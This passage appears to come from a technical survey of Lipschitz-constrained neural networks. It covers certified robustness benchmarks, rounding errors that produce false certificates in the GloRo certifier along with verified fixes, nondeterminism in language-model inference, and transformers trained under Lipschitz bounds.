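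| | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

At similar sizes, LipNeXt beats BRONet at every certified distance, though on CIFAR-10 the gain at 36/255 is only 0.6 points. AOL and SLL certify more CIFAR-10 pictures than LipNeXt at 108/255, but their clean accuracy is about ten points lower. The larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at the two larger distances on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes such losses to robust overfitting on a small dataset.

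For ImageNet, the designers trained separate networks for two distances:

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86M | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
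| LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The two-billion-parameter network has more than 20 times as many parameters as BRONet, but at 36/255 it certifies only half a percentage point more than BRONet does with generated images. The improvement is clearer at a distance of 1. Randomised smoothing with a denoiser is still far ahead at that distance, with 52.4% certified, but it needs thousands of evaluations per picture.

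LipNeXt gains more from width than from depth. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-block network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at a distance of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Deepening a 2,048-channel network from 8 to 64 blocks raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, and going to 128 blocks brought no further gain. On eight H100 processors, a pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet, partly because LipNeXt can train with low-precision numbers. Brau and colleagues note that low precision makes the guarantee depend on the arithmetic of the whole program.

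### How small the certified changes are

A Euclidean distance of 36/255 allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture to change by 0.65 of a step each. At 108/255, all the values can change by just under two steps each. Nobody would notice changes this small, although 36/255 is twice the distance that fooled the ResNet-56 described at the start.

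A change of distance 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, alters each value by about two thirds of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, and a change of distance 36/255 alters each by less than a tenth of a step. Yet at a distance of 1, LipNeXt's two-billion-parameter network is guaranteed to classify only 22.4% of the pictures correctly.

### More data, slowly

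Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, with the same amount of computation each time. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. The pattern was similar on MNIST and CIFAR-100, with smaller gains where accuracy was near chance level or near 100%. More computation on the same data helped much less.

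With all 50,000 training pictures, their network certified 62%. If the trend continued, adding a million pictures, or 4.4 doublings, would give 84%. The best 1-Lipschitz network they cite, which used a million generated images, reached 78.1%. Generated images may be less useful than real ones, and the flattening of the curve may explain some of the shortfall.

Their explanation is that certified classification cannot use some of the most informative features. They split CIFAR-10 pictures into 3,072 perpendicular patterns, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each. The weakest 2,560 patterns account for 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network using them alone classified 85% of test pictures correctly. A small change to the input can erase such faint patterns. When they kept the weakest patterns and the 16 strongest but removed those in between, an ordinary network still reached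 86%, while the certified accuracy of a 1-Lipschitz network fell from 62% to 35%.

Generated images helped every design tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These results come from the LipNeXt paper:

| Dataset, with generated images | Network | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| | LipNeXt, 256M | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
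| | LipNeXt, 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68M | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| | LipNeXt, 256M | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| | LipNeXt, 512M | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the extra images raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 6.0 points at 36/255 and by 11.6 points at 108/255. LipNeXt and BRONet differ by at most 1.3 points at the largest distance, so the data contributed far more than the choice of architecture.

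### Semidefinite constraints and interval bounds

A semidefinite constraint can bound the steepness of a whole network more tightly than the product of its layers' spectral norms. It relies on the fact that a ReLU unit's output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, and each of its two weight matrices has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. If the input changes by d and the two units' outputs change by a and b, then a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0. Since d² − (a + b)² = 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b) + (d − a + b)², and no term on the right can be negative, the output change a + b is never larger in size than d. The bound is therefore exactly 1. For larger networks, a solver searches for the multipliers of the ReLU inequalities, which are both 2 here.

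Training under such a constraint is harder, because the weights and the multipliers vary together and the problem is no longer convex. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) rewrites the constraint in new variables that make it convex, then alternates between ordinary training and the solver. The solver's computation grows with the cube of the number of units, so for larger networks the paper splits the constraint into one condition per layer. The exact solution of each condition is the squared spectral norm of that layer's matrix, so the split brings back the product bound.

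Another option is to design layers, such as the SLL layer in the table, that satisfy a semidefinite condition automatically. Sandwich, another such design, certified 35.3% of CIFAR-100 pictures at 36/255 with 26 million parameters, while LipNeXt certified 41.3% with 64 million.

Interval-bound training computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer, and trains the network to decide correctly even in the worst case these bounds allow. It puts no limit on the slope. The intervals can be much too wide. If x lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and two units both compute x, the interval for their difference runs from −0.2 to 0.2, although the difference is always 0. The method suits separate limits on how much each pixel can change, so its certified accuracies aren't comparable with the Euclidean ones above.

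### Detecting objects and filtering collisions

An object detector has to draw boxes around objects as well as name them. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SSD, a common detector, with orthogonal convolutions and GroupSort. They did not constrain the part that positions the boxes, because it is unclear how well 1-Lipschitz networks handle regression. A second version, SLipSSD, multiplies the layers' outputs by a scaling factor, which makes it more accurate but steeper.

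They tested the detectors on everyday photographs (Pascal VOC), street scenes (KITTI) and simulated landing approaches where the detector must find the runway (LARD). The score runs from 0 to 100, and a box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. One attack disrupts how the detector labels objects, and the other is meant to remove detections. The attacks had a Euclidean size of 3 on Pascal VOC and 1 on the other two datasets.

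| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Naming attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 19.5 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 37.4 |
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 75.9 |
| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 24.4 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 47.7 |

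With the limit, clean accuracy barely falls on KITTI and LARD, but it falls by 14 to 22 points on Pascal VOC. This may be because orthogonal networks cannot start from the pretrained weights that detectors normally use. Even LipSSD loses most of its accuracy on runways under the naming attack. The runway pictures have over three million values, so an attack of size 1, spread evenly, changes each value by about a seventh of a step.

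These scores come from attacks, and LipSSD provides no certificates. After the network has run, a detector compares overlapping boxes and discards duplicates, and a bound on the scores doesn't directly cover those steps. LipSSD took about twice as long to train as SSD but ran just as fast afterwards. The slope limit also combined well with adversarial training. Under attacks of size 5 that mislabel objects, which the training had not included, SLipSSD scored 53.7 and an adversarially trained SSD scored 38.4. On the naming attack used in training, SSD scored slightly higher, at 16.8 against 13.2.

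Certificates do exist for some other tasks. Brau and colleagues describe 1-Lipschitz networks that label every pixel of a medical image, and text classifiers certified against a given number of edits to the input. They also describe simulations of audio circuits, where a repeated calculation is sure to converge only if the network shrinks differences between inputs.

LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, uses a slope-limited network to select particle collisions in real time. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams described the method in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021). The limit keeps small errors in the detector readings from changing the network's score much. The limit also makes it easy to guarantee that the score never falls when certain measurements rise. If the slope of the network's output with respect to each of these measurements lies between −1 and 1, adding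 the measurements to the output gives a score with slopes between 0 and 2.

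## What happens at the scale of rounding error

The guarantees for 1-Lipschitz networks concern real numbers, but a computer stores each number with finitely many binary digits. Float32, a common format, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so its neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³, or about 0.00000012, apart. In the same range, the spacing is about 0.001 for float16, which keeps 11 digits, and about 0.008 for bfloat16, a common format for language models, which keeps 8. The spacing grows with the size of the number. Near one million, float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart.

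After each addition or multiplication, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store, so the order of additions can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and then adding 0.0027 still gives 1.

### Why a computed network is a staircase

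The formula (1 + x) − 1 equals x, so its slope is 1. But float32 arithmetic rounds 1 + x to the nearest number it can store. As x rises from 0, the computed result stays at 0 until x passes 2⁻²⁴, then jumps to 2⁻²³ and stays there until the next jump. The slope is 0 between jumps. Neighbouring float32 inputs just above 2⁻²⁴ are only 2⁻⁴⁷ apart, so the slope measured across the first jump is 2²⁴, about 17 million. Yet for x between 0 and 1, the computed result is always within 0.00000006 of x.

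A network rounds at every layer, so its computed output is also a staircase, with less regular steps. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a computed network therefore isn't a Lipschitz function. Moving two inputs closer together doesn't shrink the difference that rounding can create between their outputs. A Lipschitz bound on the exact formula holds for the computed network only to within rounding error.

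### Three faults in a certifier

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three faults in the reference implementation of GloRo, the method that abstains when it cannot certify a decision. These faults produce false certificates.

One error was in the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM, where M is a layer's matrix, and scales the result back to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing. In a layer whose only weight is 10⁻⁵, the multiplied vector has length 10⁻¹⁰, so after the division its length is 0.09 instead of 1. As a result, the program underestimated the layer's Lipschitz constant by about 6%.

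To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. The two changes cancel, so the network was about as steep as before, but the program's estimate of its steepness became far too small. The program then reported 98.42% of the 10,000 test digits as correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58, which is the false result that Brau and colleagues describe. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified digits. Someone could publish such a network online as a robust model, and anyone who checked it with GloRo's program would see it certified as robust.

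The program also mishandled ties. When comparing the winning class with the others, it skipped every class with the same score as the winner. If all the scores were equal, it had nothing left to compare and certified the decision at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs.

The remaining fault was the only one caused by rounding. Float32 rounds the square of a weight near 10⁻³⁸ to zero, so for a small network with such weights, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified every decision at every radius.

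### Approaching the norm from above

Even a correct implementation of the power method inflates the certified radius if it stops early, and it can also get stuck at an estimate that is too low. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose spectral norm is 3, starting from (1, −1) gives an estimate of 1 at every step.

Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration instead, which approaches the norm from above. Each step replaces M by MᵀM, which squares all of the matrix's stretch factors. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so taking the Frobenius norm after k steps, and then k square roots, gives an upper bound. For A, the calculation runs as follows:

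| Steps | Rows of the matrix | Frobenius norm | Bound on the spectral norm of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3.162 | 3.162 |
| 1 | (5, 4), (4, 5) | 9.055 | 3.009 |
| 2 | (41, 40), (40, 41) | 81.006 | 3.00006 |

The bound tightens quickly because squaring increases the ratio between the stretch factors. They are 3 and 1 for A but 81 and 1 after two steps, so the smaller one adds almost nothing to the Frobenius norm.

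The entries soon become enormous, so the program rescales the matrix at each step and truncates its entries to 16 decimal places. It then increases the bound by an upper limit on the resulting error. All its calculations use exact fractions. Tobler and colleagues wrote the program in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets a written specification. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices.

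The verified program certifies almost as many inputs as GloRo's original program. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo's method, it certified 95.74% of the test digits at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the digits could be robust. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, it certified 35.95% of the test images, 0.22 points lower than the original program reported. GloRo's estimates were therefore nearly right for networks trained in the intended way, and the faults matter mainly when someone chooses weights or inputs to exploit them. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. After that, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds.

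### When the network itself rounds

The verified program makes no rounding errors, but its proof assumes that the network makes none either. A global Lipschitz bound is usually loose, but Murray found that the slack doesn't always absorb the network's rounding errors. In all three networks that Tobler and colleagues had tested, some certified inputs had a float32 decision that changed within the certified radius. These radii were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a search around the certified test images found no failures.

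Murray then changed the MNIST network's weights to add one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in float32 the large numbers cause large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verified program still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3, because added constants don't affect a Lipschitz constant. For 24 of these images, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) had already shown that rounding in a certifier's own calculations can produce false certificates.

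Murray's remedy adds an allowance for rounding. A decision at x receives a certificate for radius ε only if its lead over every rival class satisfies

computed lead > Lε + E₁ + E₂.

Here L limits how fast the exact lead can change, E₁ limits the rounding error in the lead at x, and E₂ limits it at every input within ε of x. The exact lead at x is at least the computed lead minus E₁. Moving the input by ε lowers the exact lead by at most Lε, and rounding at the new input puts the computed lead at most E₂ below the exact lead there.

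Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most roughly its spectral norm, then adds its own rounding errors. Layers with a spectral norm of 1 therefore keep earlier errors from growing much, but they still add new ones.

The table shows certified accuracy in float32. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64, which has 53 binary digits of precision, to measure the size of the rounding errors.

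| Test images | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because its inputs have large norms compared with the certified radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. A network with the same architecture lost less than one point on handwritten characters. Murray also ran Gram iteration in float64 and added a proven bound on its rounding error, which cut the computation for CIFAR-10 to 20 seconds.

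Accounting for rounding doesn't reduce the number of decisions the method certifies when the network runs in float64, but in float16 the method certified none. Its limits on rounding error become useless once the number of inputs to a layer, multiplied by the format's relative rounding error, reaches 1. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the width of the billion-parameter LipNeXt, this product is 16 in bfloat16. Some processors add up low-precision products in float32, which makes the errors smaller, but Murray's theory doesn't yet cover this.

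### Tiny changes to a language model's input

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its last layer gives every possible next token a score. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, made tiny changes to the embeddings in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and measured how far the vector that enters the last layer moved. They identified three regimes, depending on the size of the change:

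- In the constant regime, the change is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays identical to the last bit. For one short prompt, this held for changes up to about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ on average.
- In the chaotic regime, rounding differences survive and grow through the layers. The output moves by about the same amount whichever direction the change takes.
- In the signal-dominated regime, which includes changes of size 0.1, the output moves more in the directions where the Jacobian is steeper.

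The last two regimes meet roughly where a change affects the output as much as rounding does. If rounding moves the output by 0.0001, a change of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ has the same effect in the steepest direction for that prompt, where the Jacobian stretches changes by a factor of 615. In a direction where the factor is 1, the change has to reach 0.0001. The same regimes appeared at larger changes in bfloat16 and at smaller ones in float64.

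Islam and colleagues then increased the change in many tiny steps, in float32, and divided how far the output moved at each step by the step size. The prompts were general-knowledge questions (TruthfulQA) and harmful requests (AdvBench). The last column gives the gap between the scores of the top two tokens.

| Model | Prompts | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Largest movement | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
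| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | 0 | 676,000 | 0.0003 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TruthfulQA | 0 | 263,000 | 0.0003 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 0 | 3,780,000 | 0.0001 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 0 | 8,840,000 | 0.0146 | 0.54 |

The median is 0 because most steps leave the output unchanged. The mean is huge because a few steps cross a jump in the output, and dividing a small jump by a far smaller step gives a large number, as with (1 + x) − 1. These ratios don't predict the effect of larger changes. For a change of 0.1, the output follows the Jacobian, whereas a ratio of 8.84 million would move it by 884,000.

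The jumps also had little effect on the choice of token. In three of the four rows, the lowest gap during the sweep equaled the mean gap to four decimal places. In the fourth, the lowest gap was 0.504, compared with a mean of 0.535.

When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny jump can change which one scores higher. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted its embedding until the top two scores were almost equal. They then tested a square grid of changes to that embedding, each at most 10⁻⁸ along either axis. The top token differed in about 16% of neighbouring pairs of grid points, and the square was split into 861 separate regions. A smooth function would have an almost straight boundary across such a small square, giving two regions, and the top token would differ in fewer than 1% of neighbouring pairs.

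Smoother training cannot remove these steps, because they come from the arithmetic. It could make them smaller by limiting how much later layers amplify early rounding errors, and larger gaps between the top tokens' scores would make them matter less often. When Islam and colleagues averaged the output over 100 slightly different inputs, a slope estimate that had been above 900 settled near 600, close to the Jacobian's 615. Averaging improves the measurement of slopes, but they didn't test whether it stabilises the choice of tokens. They also suggest that rounding explains published failure rates of 23% to 31% in teams of language-model agents, but their experiments included no such teams.

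### Higher precision and repeatable results

Rounding can change a language model's answer even when the prompt stays the same. A server groups requests into batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers, and therefore how the sum is rounded. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives identical bits every time, so concurrent processing alone doesn't explain the different answers.

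Yuan and colleagues ran four language models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the token with the highest score. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of maths problems, more than 90% of the answers differed between combinations in bfloat16 and 2.2% in float32. On 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the combinations was 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in float32.

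Near ties account for most of these differences. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared bfloat16 with float16 on the same hardware and found that 49% to 100% of prompts gave different texts, depending on the model and the task. In one test of 100 maths problems, 59 answers diverged, and in 30 of those the top two scores in bfloat16 were tied at the point of divergence. At comparable points in answers that agreed, the median gap between the top two scores was 5.9. Different wording often has no practical effect. On a set of programming tasks, one model wrote identical code in both formats only 26% of the time, but the code passed or failed the tests alike in 98% of cases. On maths problems, however, the same model's final answer changed between right and wrong 19% of the time.

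Float32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues therefore store the weights in bfloat16 and convert them to float32 just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the method still moves as much weight data as full float32. Converting the weights inside the processor's registers halves the amount of data moved. Higher precision makes variation from the order of additions rarer, and fixing that order removes it.

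Du and colleagues recalculate only the last layer in float32, and only when the top two scores are less than 0.001 apart, which happens for about 1% of tokens. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. The recalculation stopped helping with batches of eight or more requests, where errors from earlier layers dominate.

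Another approach is to keep the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. This is slower, and *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing repeatable results cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%. It also may not make results fully repeatable. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of two widely used inference programs, vLLM and SGLang. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations gave identical scores in every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, all four showed differences, for example when the program processed a long prompt in pieces.

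Qin and colleagues built an inference program called Vosti that fixes its GPU routines in advance, and proved that batching, splitting prompts and reusing earlier calculations cannot change its scores. The proof relies on some unverified components, such as the compiler. Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and it generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable modes, though more slowly than the default modes of either program. The guarantee covers identical prompts on a fixed model and setup, and does not ensure that the scores are correct. The staircase remains, so a slightly different embedding can still reverse a near tie, but it will do so the same way every time.

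## A language model trained under a Lipschitz bound

A standard language model has no finite Lipschitz constant, even in exact arithmetic. Nearly all language models are transformers, which alternate small ordinary networks, called MLPs, with attention layers, where each token draws on information from the others. An attention layer can be arbitrarily steep.

### How attention becomes arbitrarily steep

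An attention layer turns each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every key. The softmax function converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

Suppose a text has three tokens, 0, 10 and −10, and each token's query, key and value all equal its number. For the first token every dot product is 0, so the attention weights are equal and the output is 0. Raising this token to 0.001 shifts weight from −10 to 10 and raises its output to about 0.067, a slope of about 67. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, the slope at 0 is about 6,667. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the slope at such a point grows with the variance of the tokens, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

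Attention's Lipschitz constant is finite when the size of its inputs is limited. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that the set of possible inputs is finite in practice, and therefore bounded. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proved that for such inputs the constant grows at most like √n, where n is the number of tokens. On real text in the older language models BERT and GPT-2, the local constant grew only like the fourth root of n. At that rate, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would make attention about 3 times steeper, compared with 10 times in the worst case.

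Most transformers already limit the inputs to attention through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. But dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies small differences between inputs. If the standard deviation is 0.001, they grow about a thousandfold, and Brau and colleagues note that this factor increases without limit as the entries become equal.

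Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance. This gives a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any magnitude, but their bound still grows with the length n of the text, slightly faster than √n. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that is 1-Lipschitz in the token being updated when the rest of the text is fixed, however long that text is.

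### Building a transformer with a bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the dot product and changed the parts around it. They measured the size of a token's vector by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry, and the size of a whole text by the largest RMS among its tokens. The spectral norm of a square matrix is the largest factor by which it can increase a vector's RMS.

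Standard attention divides each dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query. This suits random vectors, whose dot products are typically about √d, but two aligned vectors with an RMS of 1 have a dot product of d. With d = 128, dividing by √d leaves 11.3, while dividing by d leaves 1. Newhouse and colleagues therefore divide by d. They proved that attention then has a constant of at most

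max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values. A change in the values passes through an average, which cannot enlarge it. A change in the queries shifts the weights by at most its own size times ‖k‖, and the shifted weights then act on values of size ‖v‖. If all three sizes are at most 1, attention is 1-Lipschitz. One token vector feeds all three inputs, so the design also divides the output by 3.

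Each attention layer or MLP is a block with a residual connection around it, which can double the constant even if the block is 1-Lipschitz. With 24 such connections, that allows a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues use the average

(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

instead, where N is the number of these residual connections. With 1-Lipschitz blocks, the whole stack is then 1-Lipschitz. If every block has a constant of t, the stack's constant is at most (1 + (t − 1)/N)^N, which never exceeds e^(t−1), whatever the depth. *ROAD* (2026) uses the same kind of inequality to keep the starting bound of a transformer for image work independent of its depth.

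They also removed layer normalisation, limited the token embeddings to an RMS of 1, and divided the activation function, GELU, by its maximum slope, 1.1289. After these changes, they only had to limit the weight matrices.

### Why the optimiser matters

AdamW, a common optimiser, puts no limit on the spectral norm of the update it makes to a weight matrix at each training step. Muon, a newer optimiser, changes each update to stretch all directions about equally, then multiplies it by the learning rate η, so the update's spectral norm is at most η.

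If each update has norm at most η, ordinary weight decay strictly limits the norm of the weights. Decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, so a matrix of norm w has norm at most w(1 − λη) + η after the next step. The norm therefore cannot grow once it reaches 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, a matrix of norm 10 loses 0.02 to decay and gains at most 0.02 from the update. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves a similar limit for every layer throughout training, and multiplies the limits to bound how fast the margin can change.

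The norms can still rise a long way before they reach such a limit. *Muown* (2026) found that spectral norms in a 500-million-parameter transformer trained with Muon drifted upwards together with the length of the longest row in each matrix. The paper stopped the drift by fixing the row lengths at their starting values, with the aim of improving training rather than producing certificates.

Newhouse and colleagues compared several ways to impose a chosen limit σ on a matrix's largest stretch factor after each step. Suppose σ = 1 and an update has raised the largest factor to 1.02, while another factor is 0.2.

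- **Spectral normalisation** divides the whole matrix by 1.02, which also lowers the smaller factor to 0.196.
- **Spectral soft cap** replaces W by W − αWWᵀW and then replaces the result by W + αWWᵀW. This changes each factor s to s − αs³ and then adds α times the cube of the new value. With α = 0.081, it brings 1.02 back to 1 and lowers 0.2 by only 0.003%.
- **Spectral hammer** finds the largest factor and sets it to 1. If two factors have risen to 1.02, one of them stays there, so the limit can fail.

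The soft cap provably keeps every matrix within the limit under Muon if α is chosen to offset the largest possible update. The hammer has no such guarantee, but it suits AdamW, whose updates tend to act mainly in a few directions.

In about 1,600 training runs on CIFAR-10 and 800 on Shakespeare's text, Muon gave both lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds. Two small CIFAR-10 networks both reached about 45% accuracy, but the one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,619. The Muon network also kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack.

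### What the bound costs in accuracy

A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character in Shakespeare's text correctly 60% of the time. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published model without a bound, though that model may not have been carefully tuned. Raising the bound to 6.02 lowered the loss to 1.20.

Newhouse and colleagues then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. The table includes LipsFormer, an earlier design with Lipschitz components but no limit on the weights during training. It also includes a hard cap, which approximately lowers any stretch factor above the limit to the limit.

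| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1, normalised | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8, hard cap | 10^105 | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 8, normalised | 10^134 | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
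| Weight norms up to 16, normalised | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | 10^130 | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

Matching the baseline therefore took four times as much text and an enormous Lipschitz bound. The constraints did make training more stable, since the same architecture failed to train when it had neither layer normalisation nor limits on the weights.

### Where 10^264 comes from

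The bound grows so fast because attention's Lipschitz constant depends on the size of its inputs, and the earlier layers can enlarge those inputs. A rough calculation uses 24 residual connections, half attention and half MLP, with every weight norm at the limit of 16.

An MLP has two matrices, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 16 × 16 = 256. After averaging, each MLP connection multiplies the bound by 23/24 + 256/24, or about 11.6. Twelve of these connections together multiply it by about 10^13.

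If an attention layer's input has size x, the queries, keys and values can each have size 16x, so the formula for attention gives 256x². The matrices before and after attention each contribute another factor of 16, for a total of 65,536x². Averaging reduces this to about 2,731x². Meanwhile, each pair of attention and MLP connections can enlarge the activations 47-fold:

| Attention layer | Largest possible input | Factor in the bound |
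|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 million |
| 3 | 2,200 | 10^10 |
| 12 | 2 × 10^18 | 10^40 |

Multiplying all 24 factors gives about 10^275. This is close to the published figure, given that lowering every weight norm by 4% reduces the exponent by 9. With weight norms of 1, the activations cannot grow and every factor is at most 1. The bound of 10 in the table comes mainly from a final step that multiplies the scores by 8.

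(The published formula divides an MLP's constant by 1.1289 a second time, although the rescaled GELU already has a slope of up to 1. Correcting this would raise the bound of 10 by about 6%. Spectral normalisation also let the weights exceed their limit by around 10%, because it estimated each norm with only two steps of the power method.)

### What such a bound is worth

The true constant may be far smaller than 10^264. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in that model exceeded 160, whereas the calculation allows activations of up to 10^20. But using 160 as the limit for every layer would still give about 10^107, and a measurement on one batch doesn't guarantee that activations stay below 160 on other inputs. The published bound is useless as a guarantee, because dividing any realistic margin by 10^264 gives a certified radius far below the smallest positive number float32 can store.

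Even a bound of 10 guarantees little. It limits the RMS change across all the scores, but a single score can change much more. If the model chooses among 50,000 tokens, the top token's lead can shrink by up to √(2 × 50,000) × 10, or about 3,200, per unit of change in the input. With a lead of 5, the top token is guaranteed to stay the same only for input changes smaller than about 0.0016, while two perpendicular embeddings with an RMS of 1 are 1.4 apart. The guarantee therefore covers tiny changes to the embeddings but not replacing a word. It also assumes exact arithmetic, but the model multiplies its matrices in an 8-bit format.

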